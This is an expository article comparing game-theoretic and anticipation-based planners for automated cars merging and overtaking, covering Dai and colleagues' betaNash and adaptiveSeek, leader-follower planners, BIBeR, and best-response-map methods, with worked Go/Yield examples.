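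The last two terms contain what Dai and colleagues call a risk premium, after the extra return that investors demand for taking a risk. It lowers a car's score before the car touches anything, much as a driver grows uneasy when another car comes too close. For two cars in the same lane, the formula subtracts about 0.09 per step from each car's score when their centres are 20 metres apart, 1.1 at 15 metres and 7 at 10 metres. Two cars side by side in the middle of their own lanes lose almost nothing, because the penalty fades once their centres are more than 2 metres apart sideways.

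The risk premium also makes the problem much easier to compute. Nobody can predict exactly how a car will move, so a full model would have to weigh many possible motions by their probabilities. Dai and colleagues point out that this is hard even with a single decision-maker. With a risk premium, the cars keep far enough apart that small errors matter less, so the program can treat every motion as certain.

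The weights penalize slowing down only lightly. Driving at 25 m/s instead of 31 adds a penalty of less than 0.04 per step, or about 0.9 over five seconds. Following another car at 15 metres for a single step adds a larger penalty than that. As in the Go/Yield merge, a car gains little by going first and loses a great deal in a collision.

In the staggered start, the merging car is only 10 metres ahead, so if it changed lanes at once, each car would incur a penalty of 7 per step. The cars need to widen the gap to nearly 20 metres in about 2.4 seconds, before the barrier penalty sets in. If they split the adjustment equally, the merging car speeds up and the other slows down at roughly 1.7 m/s², well within the limits for comfort.

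Dai and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and call them somewhat arbitrary, though they found the results stable as long as the weights did not change too much. Some of the values don't look much like real driving. A 20-metre gap at 112 km/h is about two-thirds of a second, much less than the two seconds driving instructors usually recommend, yet these cars receive almost no penalty for it.

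### Solving the merge with betaNash

betaNash uses iterated best response. Each car has 80 decision variables (40 accelerations and 40 steering angles), and the program works as follows:

1. It starts from a guess, for example that neither car accelerates or steers during the 8 seconds.
2. It holds one car's 80 numbers fixed and searches for the 80 numbers that give the other car the highest total utility.
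3. It does the same with the cars' roles reversed, using the latest plan for each.
4. It checks whether either car could still gain by changing its plan, and repeats steps 2 and 3 if so.
5. When neither car can gain, it moves both cars through their complete plans.

The searches in steps 2 and 3 are difficult because the utility has many local peaks, where any small change lowers the utility but a large one might raise it. The merging car, for example, could have one good plan that passes ahead of the other car and another that drops behind it, with only bad plans in between. The program therefore uses basin-hopping, which climbs to the nearest peak, jumps randomly, climbs again, and keeps track of the best peak so far.

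To confirm that the result was an equilibrium, Dai and colleagues varied each decision variable while holding the others at their solved values, and found that every variable was at its best point. This test is weaker than the definition of an equilibrium, which requires that no car could gain by changing its whole plan. A merging car would have to change dozens of accelerations together to switch from a front merge to a rear merge. Braking for two seconds could improve the outcome even if braking harder for a single step makes it worse. The random jumps give some protection against such mistakes, but they can't guarantee that the search has found the best plan.

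### Solving it with adaptiveSeek

In adaptiveSeek, each car chooses only its next acceleration and steering angle. At every 0.2-second step, each car's program does the following:

1. It reads the current positions, speeds and headings.
2. It projects the neighbour's motion 3 seconds ahead. It assumes that a neighbour in its lane will keep its speed and heading. If the projected path crosses the line between the lanes, it assumes that the neighbour will complete the lane change.
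3. It projects its own car's path for each candidate action, assuming that the car keeps up the action and straightens into the new lane if it crosses the line.
4. It scores each candidate. It averages the speed and lane terms over the 3 seconds, counts comfort only for the first step, and takes the worst moment for the barrier and collision terms.
5. It carries out the best candidate for 0.2 seconds and then starts again.

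The projected lane changes use a steering rule from Stanley, the robot car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge. The general method can weigh several paths for each neighbour, but in this merge the rule in step 2 gives the neighbour one path at a time, depending on whether it seems to be changing lanes.

At each step, adaptiveSeek chooses only two numbers, so it can try every combination on a grid. With 41 values for each number, there would be 1,681 combinations. An equally fine grid over betaNash's 80 variables would have about 10¹²⁹, so betaNash has to rely on a search that could miss the best plan. Dai and colleagues found that basin-hopping did not work well for adaptiveSeek, but with so few combinations they did not need it.

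Scoring the worst moment also makes adaptiveSeek more cautious. In betaNash, one step at the full collision penalty lowers a car's reward by 14, which the car could in principle make up with 14 steps at full speed. In adaptiveSeek, the average speed reward can never exceed 1, so no amount of fast driving makes up for one such predicted moment.

### The merges that each program produced

Both programs produced a front merge from the staggered start and a rear merge from the level start. In the front merge, the car in the blocked lane sped up and then moved over, while the car in the open lane slowed to make room and later caught up. In the rear merge, the car in the open lane sped up and edged away from the merging car, which slowed down, moved in behind it and then sped up again. The two programs' paths were nearly identical, except that with betaNash the car in the open lane swerved slightly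 more to make room.

| | betaNash | adaptiveSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered start | Front merge, occasionally rear | Front merge |
| Level start | Rear merge | Rear merge |
| Time to complete the manoeuvre | 5 to 6 seconds | At least 2 seconds longer |
| What each car must have about the other | Its whole plan | Its current position, speed and heading |

The extra 2 seconds are a large part of an 8-second simulation. Dai and colleagues conclude that the cars coordinated more efficiently with betaNash. This is likely because betaNash gives the car in the open lane the other car's whole plan, so it can start to make room before the other car turns. With adaptiveSeek, the car in the open lane has to wait for a sign of the lane change. The more cautious scoring may also contribute, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

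When Dai and colleagues started betaNash from random guesses, the staggered start occasionally led to a rear merge. They don't report how often, only that it was much less likely than the front merge. So the barrier merge, like the simple Go/Yield game, has at least two equilibria, one for each order of the cars. They found no others.

Dai and colleagues note that iterated best response might always reach the same equilibrium if the game were supermodular, which roughly means that each player gains more from raising their own action when the others raise theirs. They doubt that this merge is supermodular. Even a supermodular game can have several equilibria. The blockage game is supermodular because a car gains from moving over only if the other car moves too, yet both holding and both moving are equilibria.

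### How the computation grows with the number of cars

Each round of betaNash checks every car's plan against every other car at every step, so the work grows at least as fast as N² × T, where N is the number of cars and T the number of steps. Going from 2 cars to 10 multiplies the work per round by at least 25, and more rounds may be needed. The cars also update their plans in turn, which makes it hard to spread the work over several processors. They could all update at once, but in the Go/Yield game that procedure never settles. The method also needs the set of cars to stay the same for the whole planning period, although cars constantly join and leave a stretch of highway.

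With adaptiveSeek, each car considers only its neighbours, so going from 2 cars to 10 multiplies the total computation by about 5. If each car does its own calculation on board, the computing time hardly grows. Cars can also enter or leave at any step, because each step uses a new observation of the road.

Newer solvers have weakened the objection that equilibria take too long to compute. *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (2026) presents a solution for eight cars merging into the same lane. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, solved games among up to six cars, typically in 2.1 seconds. That is fast enough for a simulator but too slow for a car that replans five times a second.

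### Why Dai and colleagues prefer anticipation in mixed traffic

Dai and colleagues see betaNash mainly as a benchmark. Since it requires both cars' utility functions, they assume that both cars in this simulation are automated and controlled by a roadside computer. They give three reasons why it would not suit roads that automated cars share with human drivers.

They doubt that drivers' payoffs are common knowledge, a problem that a Bayesian game could ease only with even more computation. They also argue that human drivers can't be expected to find a Nash equilibrium in real time. Their third concern is the amount of computation required.

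The objection about common knowledge applies to betaNash more than to equilibrium in general, since two drivers can play an equilibrium without common knowledge, as Aumann and Brandenburger showed. A program like betaNash calculates the other car's action from that car's utility function. If the function is wrong, or the other driver doesn't follow the solution, the calculated action is wrong.

adaptiveSeek replaces that calculation with a forecast. Dai and colleagues argue that the cars still coordinate implicitly, and that they need not use the same algorithm, as long as each can reasonably anticipate what the others do. This would allow the method to handle traffic that includes human drivers.

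Under the rule in step 2, the cars can coordinate implicitly, without sending messages, because a slight turn is enough to signal a merge. A car in the middle of the blocked lane is 1.85 metres from the line between the lanes, and at 31 m/s it covers 93 metres in 3 seconds. Once it points about 1.1 degrees towards the line, its projected path crosses into the open lane, and the other car can begin to make room.

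However, the forecast does not use the barrier, so until the merging car turns, the other car's program projects it straight ahead, through the barrier. A human driver would expect the merge as soon as they saw the barrier, because they know the other driver doesn't want to hit it. adaptiveSeek does not use other drivers' preferences, and in this case that leaves out a useful clue that everyone on the road could see.

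### What a merge between two identical cars can show

In each run, both cars use the same program with the same weights, so each car forecasts a neighbour that plans exactly as it does. Dai and colleagues did not test mixed traffic, such as an adaptiveSeek car paired with a betaNash car, a recorded human driver, or an adaptiveSeek car with different settings.

With a look-ahead of 1 second instead of 3, both within the range that Dai and colleagues recommend, the merging car would have to point about 3.4 degrees towards the line, instead of 1.1, before the other car's projection showed a lane change. A merging car that expected the other driver to make room early might then get no response until it was well into its turn.

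A human driver could cause a larger error. Suppose a driver in the open lane notices the barrier and speeds up at 2 m/s² to close the gap. The merging car's program assumes the human's speed is constant, so its forecast for 3 seconds ahead puts the human 9 metres too far back. That is almost all of the 10-metre lead in the staggered start. Replanning updates the human's position and speed every 0.2 seconds, but each new forecast has the same error for as long as the human keeps accelerating.

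The two starting positions also make it fairly easy to settle which car goes first. A 10-metre lead favours the merging car, and in the level start the barrier favours the other car. The natural order must switch somewhere between these positions. Two programs, or two drivers, are most likely to disagree near that point, and the simulation has no starts there.

The programs did not use the same utility function either. For adaptiveSeek, Dai and colleagues moved the point where the barrier penalty reaches half its full size from 5 to 10 metres before the barrier, so that both cars would detect the barrier at the start. At 31 m/s, this brings the penalty forward by only 0.16 seconds, and they had argued in advance that a program with a shorter horizon may need a different risk premium. Still, they changed the setting to make the merge work, and they give no result for adaptiveSeek with the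 original margin. The close match between the two sets of paths is therefore evidence that anticipation can come close to an equilibrium after adjustment, but not that it will do so on a road for which nobody has adjusted it.

### A deterministic program does not settle who goes first

Dai and colleagues say an advantage of adaptiveSeek is that it does not seem to have the problem of multiple equilibria. Its grid search is deterministic, so the same starting conditions always produce the same merge.

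But this predictability comes from running one program on both cars. If two cars both follow the deterministic rule "go unless the other car is clearly ahead" and arrive level, both go. To coordinate, one car has to go when the other yields. A deterministic search doesn't ensure this when two companies have written the programs.

betaNash would be just as predictable if it always began from the same guess and used the same sequence of random jumps. The rear merge appeared because Dai and colleagues varied the guess. This revealed that the game has two solutions. adaptiveSeek has no joint plan to vary, so a similar experiment can't reveal them, but the car in the blocked lane can still go either first or second. If each car ran betaNash separately from its own random guess, one could act on the front merge and the other on the rear merge, an equilibrium mismatch. The simulation avoids this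 because a single program computes both plans.

### Why betaNash's equilibrium is weaker than the paper claims

betaNash finds an open-loop equilibrium, although Dai and colleagues say it finds a subgame perfect one. Subgame perfection requires more, because the drivers' strategies must be best responses to each other from every situation that could arise, including situations that nobody planned to reach.

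In an open-loop equilibrium, each driver chooses a whole sequence of actions at the start. In a feedback equilibrium, each driver chooses a rule for what to do in every situation. In *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games*, Di and Lamperski (2020) note that an open-loop equilibrium does not adjust if the situation changes, whereas a feedback equilibrium is subgame perfect. In *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024) classify iterated best response over trajectories, the method betaNash uses, as open-loop.

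The Go/Yield merge shows the difference if A moves first and B sees what A has done before choosing. The payoffs stay the same.

"A yields, B goes" is an equilibrium when the drivers move at the same moment. It is also an equilibrium, called open-loop, when they fix their actions in advance.

Now suppose the drivers choose rules instead. If A has already taken the gap, B gets 1 by yielding and −20 by going, so B yields. If A has yielded, B does better by going. A anticipates this, so A goes and gets 3. "A yields, B goes" is not subgame perfect, because it depends on B crashing into A if A goes, which B would never choose once A was in the gap. An open-loop equilibrium can contain empty threats of this kind.

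Dai and colleagues base their claim on the Bellman equation, a standard tool for planning over time. Under this equation, the best plan from now on is the best action now, followed by the best plan from the resulting situation. In their version, the value of each car's future depends on the other cars' remaining actions, which stay fixed whatever the car does. The equation therefore shows that no car could do better by changing its plan halfway through if the others kept to theirs. It doesn't account for how the others would react if a car did something different. In the example, A's decision to yield satisfies the equation at every step, given that B's plan is to go.

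Rowold and colleagues explain that with one player and no disturbances, the open-loop and feedback solutions follow the same path. With two or more players whose interests are not exactly opposed, the paths generally differ even without disturbances. In the researchers' racing simulations, the two kinds of solution could lead to fundamentally different behaviour.

Open-loop equilibria are used because they are much easier to compute. *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) explains that, in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, an open-loop equilibrium involves one optimisation problem per player, while a feedback equilibrium requires a sequence of nested equilibrium problems, one for every time step. Dai and colleagues mention that their formulation avoids the difficulties of dynamic programming. It does so by leaving out the cars' reactions to each other.

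Running betaNash again at every step would solve part of the problem, because the cars would respond to what had actually happened. Dai and colleagues say this replanning would be necessary once the model includes noise. But each new plan would still treat the other car's future actions as fixed. In the example, B would yield if A took the gap, but A might never try it, because A's plan treats B's decision to go as fixed.

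adaptiveSeek also holds the other car's motion fixed while it compares its own candidate actions. The motion comes from extrapolation, whereas in betaNash it comes from the other car's solved plan. In both programs, then, a car chooses the best path around another car that will not react to it. This may be part of the reason why the two sets of paths look so alike, and it means that their similarity is not evidence about cars that take each other's reactions into account.

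### adaptiveSeek as a model of human drivers

Two papers from 2025 use adaptiveSeek to simulate human drivers. Both deal with stop-and-go waves, in which cars in dense traffic repeatedly brake and speed up again, sometimes without an accident or bottleneck to cause it. In 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues showed this with 22 drivers on a circular track. In a later experiment, Shin-ichi Tadaki and colleagues put 10 to 40 cars on a ring 314 metres around, inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya.

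*Calibration of Human Driving Behavior and Preference Using Naturalistic Traffic Data* (2021) aimed to infer drivers' preferences statistically from how they drive, and led to estimates for the 22 drivers in Sugiyama's experiment. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) averaged these estimates and added small differences between drivers. Each simulated driver watches only the car ahead, assumes it will hold its speed, and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. The driver wants to travel at about 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) and avoid a collision.

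Shen and colleagues then simulated Tadaki's ring without refitting the model to it. Early in each 1,000-second run, they made a single car brake gently for up to 6 seconds. With few cars the disturbance died out, but with 27 or more it grew into a lasting wave. The simulated speeds and traffic flows closely matched those in the experiment, although the change from smooth to jammed traffic was more abrupt in the simulation. Cars occasionally collided in very long simulations, which Shen and colleagues prevented by enlarging the risk premium slightly and reducing the random variation in acceleration.

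They also tested whether a single automated car could dissolve the wave. The car drove like the others but aimed for a lower speed. With 30 cars on the ring, a target between about 2.5 and 6.3 m/s broke up the wave, and the best target was close to 6.3. With a higher target, the wave persisted, and with a lower one, the automated car held everyone up. With 28 cars on the ring, the best setting raised average speed by 20.5% and reduced the difference between the fastest and slowest cars by 82%. With 36 cars, the figures were 5.6% and 54%.

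Huang and Hu (2025), in *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, a companion paper with the same main title, removed the randomness and made all the drivers identical. They found that either smooth flow or a stop-and-go wave can last indefinitely, depending on the starting conditions, at densities between about 0.082 and 0.090 cars per metre, which is 26 to 28 cars on Tadaki's ring. These two patterns are not Nash equilibria, but they are further reason to doubt that a deterministic planner removes the problem of multiple outcomes.

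Huang and Hu also found that a speed advisory could remove the wave. With 28 cars, a wave persisted when drivers aimed for 10 m/s and died out when they aimed for 9 m/s. The advisory changes how fast the drivers want to go, so they don't need to solve a game or send each other messages.

The ring-road results support adaptiveSeek as a model of car following, but they provide much less evidence about merging. On a single-lane ring nobody can overtake, so drivers mostly adapt to the car ahead and never have to decide who goes first. Huang and Hu point out that older models, in which drivers simply adjust their speed to the gap ahead, produce a very similar pattern of smooth flow, waves, and densities where either can occur.

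Both papers state that adaptiveSeek approximates a Nash equilibrium well, and both cite the barrier merge as the evidence. Neither solves the ring road as a game, so the papers can't show which approach describes the drivers better. Khakpour and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded intersection traffic and found that solving the game predicted cars' positions 0.33 metres more accurately on average than planning around fixed forecasts.

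Huang and Hu suggest combining the approaches. If cars could exchange messages fast enough, they could repeat adaptiveSeek several times before acting, each responding to the others' latest choices. Huang and Hu expect the result to be close to a Nash equilibrium and think it could keep traffic flowing smoothly at higher densities, but they do not test either idea. The cars would then be coordinating explicitly and would again need a radio link or a central controller.

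## Cars that plan around the response they predict

The simplest way to anticipate other drivers, called predict-then-plan, is to forecast where their cars will be and then plan a path that keeps clear of them. adaptiveSeek works this way, as did most published planners when *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the field. The forecast may assume constant speed or come from a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Either way, the planner treats the other cars as obstacles that move along fixed paths.

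### Why a fixed forecast makes a car too cautious

Suppose the cars on a main road travel at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with 12 metres between them. A merging car is 4.5 metres long and its planner requires 5 metres of clearance at each end, so it needs a gap of 14.5 metres. If the planner forecasts constant speeds for the other cars, it finds no gap large enough, and the car waits until the ramp runs out. But if the driver behind one of the gaps slowed at 1 m/s² for three seconds, that gap would grow to 16.5 metres. Many drivers would do this for a car that edged towards the lane, but the planner misses this option because its forecast doesn't change with the merging car's actions.

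A better forecast does not solve the problem if it still ignores the car's own plan. Distelzweig and colleagues explain that networks which predict each car separately in effect average over everything the surrounding cars might do. In the Go/Yield merge, suppose that main-road drivers go 95% of the time when the merging car hangs back and 5% of the time when it noses in, and that the records contain both cases equally often. A network that ignores the merging car, A, would give the main-road car, B, a 50% chance of going. Going then appears to have an expected payoff for A of 3 − 23 × 0.5 = −8.5, compared with 0.5 for yielding, so A waits. If the network predicts B's response to each of A's options separately, the expected payoff is 3 − 23 × 0.05 = 1.85 for going and 0.95 for yielding, so A should go.

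Fisac and colleagues connect this excessive caution to the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in a dense crowd finds every path blocked and stops, even though people would have stepped aside.

### Planning on the other driver's best response

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planner that takes the other driver's reaction into account. It uses a leader-follower model, with the automated car as leader. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), argues, as Dai and colleagues later did, that a Nash equilibrium takes too much computation and that people do not solve games in everyday tasks. Sadigh adds that it is unclear which equilibrium to select.

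The planner solves one optimisation inside another. Let x₀ be the current situation, u_R the automated car's plan for the next few moments, u_H the human driver's plan, and R_R and R_H their total rewards. The inner problem gives the human's best response to a candidate plan:

u_H*(x₀, u_R) = argmax R_H(x₀, u_R, u_H), over all u_H

The outer problem chooses the plan that works out best for the car, given that response:

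u_R* = argmax R_R(x₀, u_R, u_H*(x₀, u_R)), over all u_R

The car carries out the first step of its plan and then replans. To improve a candidate plan, the planner needs to know how the human's best response would shift if the plan changed slightly. At a best response, no small change raises the human's reward any further, so the slope of that reward is zero. The slope must stay at zero when the car's plan changes, and this condition determines the shift:

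∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R]

To see the effect of this influence term, suppose that A accelerates towards a gap at x m/s² while B brakes at y m/s². A's payoff is (1 + ½y)x − ½x², so A gains more from accelerating when B brakes harder. B's payoff is xy − y². Its second derivative in y is −2 and the cross term is 1, so the formula gives ½, and B brakes half as hard as A accelerates. A planner that accounts for this response replaces y with ½x and chooses an acceleration of 2 m/s², while a planner that forecasts no braking chooses 1 m/s². In the Nash equilibrium, A accelerates at 4/3 m/s².

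| How A plans | A's acceleration | A's payoff if B responds | A's payoff if B does not brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast that B holds its speed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Leader | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

The leader does best if B responds and worst if B does not.

Sadigh and colleagues assumed that the human's reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed, heading, position in the lane and distance to other cars. They estimated the weights from one person's driving in a simulator by finding those that made the recorded choices most likely. This assumed that drivers choose actions with higher rewards exponentially more often.

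The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. When it treated the human as a moving obstacle, the car merged behind, but when it anticipated the human's response, it merged ahead and expected the human to brake. Ten people then drove against it in a simple simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In each of three scenarios, the car either followed an ordinary reward for speed and safety or received an extra reward for a particular effect on the human:

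- To slow the human down, the car moved in front, and people drove significantly slower.
- To make the human change lanes, the car straddled two lanes, and people moved to the side that the reward favoured.
- To make the human cross an intersection first, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first.

All three effects were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), though people did not respond exactly as the model predicted. The study varied the car's goals, not its planning method, so it shows that the car could influence drivers but not that planning around their response works better than predicting their actions first and then planning. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, compared the two methods and found that the car was more efficient when it planned around the human's response. They also let the car nudge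 towards another driver to find out how attentive that driver was.

### When the other driver does not follow

The leader-follower model assumes that the human takes the car's plan as given and adapts to it. Sadigh writes that this would not work well in adversarial situations, though she expects it to be good enough for everyday ones.

In the Go/Yield merge, A leads by going. Compared with yielding to B, A gains 2 points if B follows and loses 21 if B goes too, so going has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that B goes is below 2/23, or 8.7%. With a crash payoff of −200, the limit is about 1%, and few engineers could be that sure of an unfamiliar driver.

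If B also plans as the leader, it goes for the same reason that A does, and the cars collide, as two of Kataria and colleagues' scale cars did. Two automated cars running the same leader-follower program have this problem, since each treats the other as the follower. Replanning may not prevent the collision, because each new plan again assumes that the other car is about to give way.

Fisac and colleagues saw this kind of persistent error in simulation. They put a car with this type of planner, which planned two seconds ahead, behind a human-driven car that held a steady 24 m/s. At every step the planner predicted that the human would accelerate as hard as possible and get out of the way. The human never did, so the automated car had to brake abruptly and stayed behind.

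They trace the error to what the model assumes the human knows. To respond to a plan several seconds long, the human would have to see or guess all of it in advance. In predict-then-plan, the car adapts to a human who ignores it. This model also makes the reverse mistake, because it has the human adapt to a car they cannot influence.

### Leading one step at a time

Fisac and colleagues' own planner divides the problem between two levels. The upper level looks 5 seconds ahead in half-second steps and solves a leader-follower game with a simplified model of the cars' motion. The lower level plans the next half-second with a realistic model. The method works as follows:

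1. The program divides the possible situations into a grid, defined by the cars' relative position and speed and by where they are across the road. One version has 73,831 grid points and another, which also lets the human change lanes, has 226,800.
2. Starting from the last half-second and working backwards, it calculates for every grid point how the human would respond to each action the car could take now.
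3. It chooses the car's best action, given those responses, and records the value of being in that situation.
4. On the road, the lower level adds the recorded value of the situation in which its short plan would end to the plan's own reward.

At each step the human responds only to the car's current action, and the car then chooses again from the new situation. The car and the human can therefore influence each other over time, as they can in feedback equilibria, which Dai and colleagues' betaNash did not compute.

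In this model, the chance that the human chooses an action grows exponentially with its payoff, so the human sometimes chooses a worse response. A confidence setting determines how steeply the chance grows. In the Go/Yield merge, with the setting at 1, B almost never goes once A has gone. At 0.1, B goes 11% of the time, so A does slightly better by yielding. Similarly, in simulations by Fisac and colleagues, the car overtook a slower human at a setting of 1 but stayed behind at settings below 0.3.

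They compared the full planner with its lower level alone, against a simulated human:

| Scenario | Lower level alone | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Merge from ahead of the human | Merged slowly | Merged quickly |
| Merge from behind the human | Overtook but did not merge | Overtook and merged in front |
| Overtake a human in the same lane | Accelerated, then braked and stayed behind | Overtook |

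In the last scenario, the version that allowed for the human changing lanes began by driving up close behind to press the human to move over, and overtook on the other side only if that failed. The version that assumed the human would stay in the lane reached 39.94 m/s (144 km/h), nearly 5 m/s above its target speed. Fisac and colleagues argue that the car's aggressiveness depends on the reward its designers choose, which could penalise forcing others to manoeuvre abruptly. The rewards in these tests favoured being ahead of the human.

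With Sadigh and colleagues' influence term added to the lower level, the cars in the harder merge moved over before they had passed the human, and collided. The same cars merged safely when the lower level used iterated best response without that term. A car that counts on others to make room may move before they have done so.

The human drivers in these tests were all simulated and knew the car's path for the next half-second, so the results are little evidence of how the method would work with people who notice the car late. The method handles only two cars because the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars.

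### Iterated best response with learned forecasts

Distelzweig and colleagues combine a learned forecast with iterated best response in a planner called BIBeR, for Bayesian Iterative Best Response. It plans 4 seconds ahead and works as follows:

1. A neural network, LAformer, reads the last 2 seconds of traffic and a lane map. For each nearby car, it proposes five possible paths and gives each a probability.
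2. A rule-based generator proposes 128 paths for the planner's own car, including lane changes, all equally likely at first.
3. The program checks every pair of paths for collisions and near misses.
4. It takes the cars in turn, starting with its own, and scores each path. A path loses points if it conflicts with paths that the other cars are likely to take. The planner's own paths also earn points for progress and comfort.
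5. It multiplies the weight of each path by e^(cR), where R is the path's score and c measures how far the program trusts its picture of that driver.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 ten times, drives the first part of its best path, and plans again.

Suppose the network predicts a 70% chance that the driver behind a gap will keep speed and a 30% chance that the driver will brake. To simplify, assume the planner's car is certain to change lanes and will be hit if the driver keeps speed, with a collision penalty of 1.5 points. With c = 1, one round multiplies the weight of keeping speed by e^(−1.5), or 0.22, which raises the chance of braking to 66%. A second round raises it to 90%. With c = 0.5, the first round raises it only to 48%. The real formula spreads the penalty over all the car's candidate paths, so the shift per round is usually smaller.

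The program sets c by checking its past forecasts. After each step, it compares where the other car went with two predictions, one from the network alone and one adjusted by the game, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the adjusted prediction is better. If a driver keeps ignoring the car, c falls and BIBeR returns to something like predict-then-plan. A fixed leader-follower model lacks this safeguard, which in simulations improved scores for keeping a safe time to collision, mostly in lane changes.

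A classical solver needs the other drivers' payoffs, but BIBeR uses learned probabilities instead. It multiplies each path's probability by a factor that depends on the score, so the logarithm of the probability in effect becomes the driver's payoff for that path. BIBeR therefore treats a path that drivers rarely take as one they dislike, whatever the reason. The collision penalties are still set by hand, and BIBeR assumes that all drivers want equally to avoid a collision.

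Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded driving, and on interPlan, a set of 80 difficult hand-made scenarios. Thirty of these are lane changes in light, medium or dense traffic. The other cars followed either a simple rule for keeping their distance or SMART, a learned model that drives more like a person. The scores below are out of 100.

| Planner | How it treats other cars | Lane changes, rule-based traffic | Lane changes, learned traffic | Routine driving, learned traffic |
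|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Fixed forecasts; cannot change lanes | 61.6 | 54.1 | 89.1 |
| GameFormer | Predicts and plans for all cars jointly | 30.5 | 38.0 | 78.1 |
| DTPP | Forecasts depend on its own plan | 67.9 | 45.9 | 62.4 |
| SPDM | Fixed forecasts; can change lanes | 84.1 | 63.4 | 88.5 |
| BIBeR | Iterated best response | 81.2 | 70.0 | 87.4 |

SPDM is the most informative comparison for BIBeR because both planners choose from paths made by SPDM's generator. SPDM assumes that other cars hold their speed, yet it scores far above the older planners on lane changes, so much of BIBeR's lead over PDM-Closed seems to come from having lane changes to choose from. The game adds 6.6 points in learned traffic, an improvement of about 11% across 30 scenarios. It adds nothing in routine driving or in rule-based traffic, although a variant that first filters its paths with constant-speed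 forecasts slightly beats SPDM there.

In the learned-traffic lane changes, BIBeR was much better than SPDM at keeping a safe time to collision, scoring 87 against 67, but it was worse for comfort and scored 50 against 52 for progress. The lack of a gain in progress is unexpected, because predict-then-plan is supposed to be too timid. Forecasting how others will react seems to have helped BIBeR choose safer gaps more than it helped it move faster.

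BIBeR updates its own car first, so the other cars adapt to it. When Distelzweig and colleagues updated BIBeR's own car last, the method behaved more like predict-then-plan and scored much worse. As in the Go/Yield game, updating first gives a car something like the role of leader. If two cars both ran BIBeR, each would update its own car first.

They also tried replacing LAformer with a network that predicts all the cars together, and the score on the full interPlan set fell from 55.6 to 49.4. They attribute the drop to the joint forecast, which already fixes who goes first, so BIBeR has to plan around that order even when another would be better for its car.

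Ten rounds bring the computing time to 257 milliseconds, too slow for a car that replans ten times a second. Two rounds performed almost as well, and Distelzweig and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation to run in real time.

### Reaching an equilibrium without the other driver's payoffs

BIBeR suggests that a planner can work without knowing other drivers' payoffs if it knows enough about their behaviour. *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) proves this for a class of two-player games. Player 1 knows their own costs but not player 2's, and has a map that gives player 2's best response to anything player 1 might do. The map could come from observation, simulation or a learned model.

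Player 1 starts with any plan and repeats two steps:

1. Look up player 2's response to the current plan.
2. Treat that response as fixed, and move the plan a short way in the direction that lowers player 1's own cost, staying within the allowed actions.

In the example where A accelerates and B brakes, A needs only the map y = ½x, not B's payoff formula. If A starts at x = 0 and each time moves half as far as the slope suggests, its plan goes to 0.5, 0.81, 1.01, 1.13 and so on, approaching the Nash equilibrium value of 4/3.

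The result is a Nash equilibrium rather than a leader-follower solution because A ignores its own influence on B in the second step. If A took into account that B brakes harder when A accelerates harder, the same map would lead A to the leader's choice of 2. A can know how B responds in either case, but it exploits that knowledge only as a leader.

Rabbani and colleagues' guarantee depends on three numbers:

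- μ measures how sharply player 1's cost curves around its lowest point.
- L₁₂ is the most that the slope of player 1's cost can change per unit of change in player 2's action.
- L₂ is the most that player 2's response can change per unit of change in player 1's plan.

If μ > L₁₂L₂, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the procedure approaches it from any starting point as long as the steps are small enough. Each step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by at least a fixed percentage. In the example, μ is 1 and L₁₂ and L₂ are both ½, so the condition holds easily. Intuitively, player 1's own costs must hold its best plan in place at least as strongly as player 2's reactions push it away.

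If the map is never off by more than ε, the final distance from the equilibrium is at most a constant times ε. For player 1's plan, the constant is αL₁₂/(1 − ρ), where α is the step size and ρ is the fraction of the distance that can remain after each step. If A overestimates B's braking by 0.1 m/s² in the example, A settles on 1.40 instead of 1.33. Rabbani and colleagues tested the bound with two players who pull a cart in opposite directions. With their numbers, the constant is about 1.06 for player 1's plan and 2.03 for the forecast of player 2's plan. The measured errors grew roughly in proportion to ε and stayed below the bounds.

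These conditions do not hold when two cars are settling who takes a gap. The theorem guarantees a single equilibrium, but the Go/Yield merge has two pure equilibria. As A edges forward, B's response jumps at some point from going to yielding, so L₂ is enormous and the condition fails. The method also requires that each player's allowed actions do not depend on the other's, so a rule that two cars may not occupy the same space has to be built into the costs. The method seems better suited to deciding how much room to make once the order of the cars is clear.

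### When repeated anticipation becomes an equilibrium

Anticipation and equilibrium differ less in procedure than their definitions suggest. A car that forecasts B's motion and responds to it has completed one round of best response. If it then predicts how B would respond to that plan, and responds to that prediction, it has completed two. Experimenters who study reasoning in games count similar rounds, which they call levels, and find that most people stop after a few.

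In *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games*, Williams, Goldfain and colleagues (2017) raced a one-fifth-scale truck against a skilled human driver, using a controller that runs iterated best response on both vehicles' plans. If the plans settle, they are a Nash equilibrium, but they may cycle instead, as the Go/Yield plans do when both cars update at once. Williams and colleagues accept this because a race keeps changing, which may break the cycle, and because the rounds can still give a useful forecast of the opponent.

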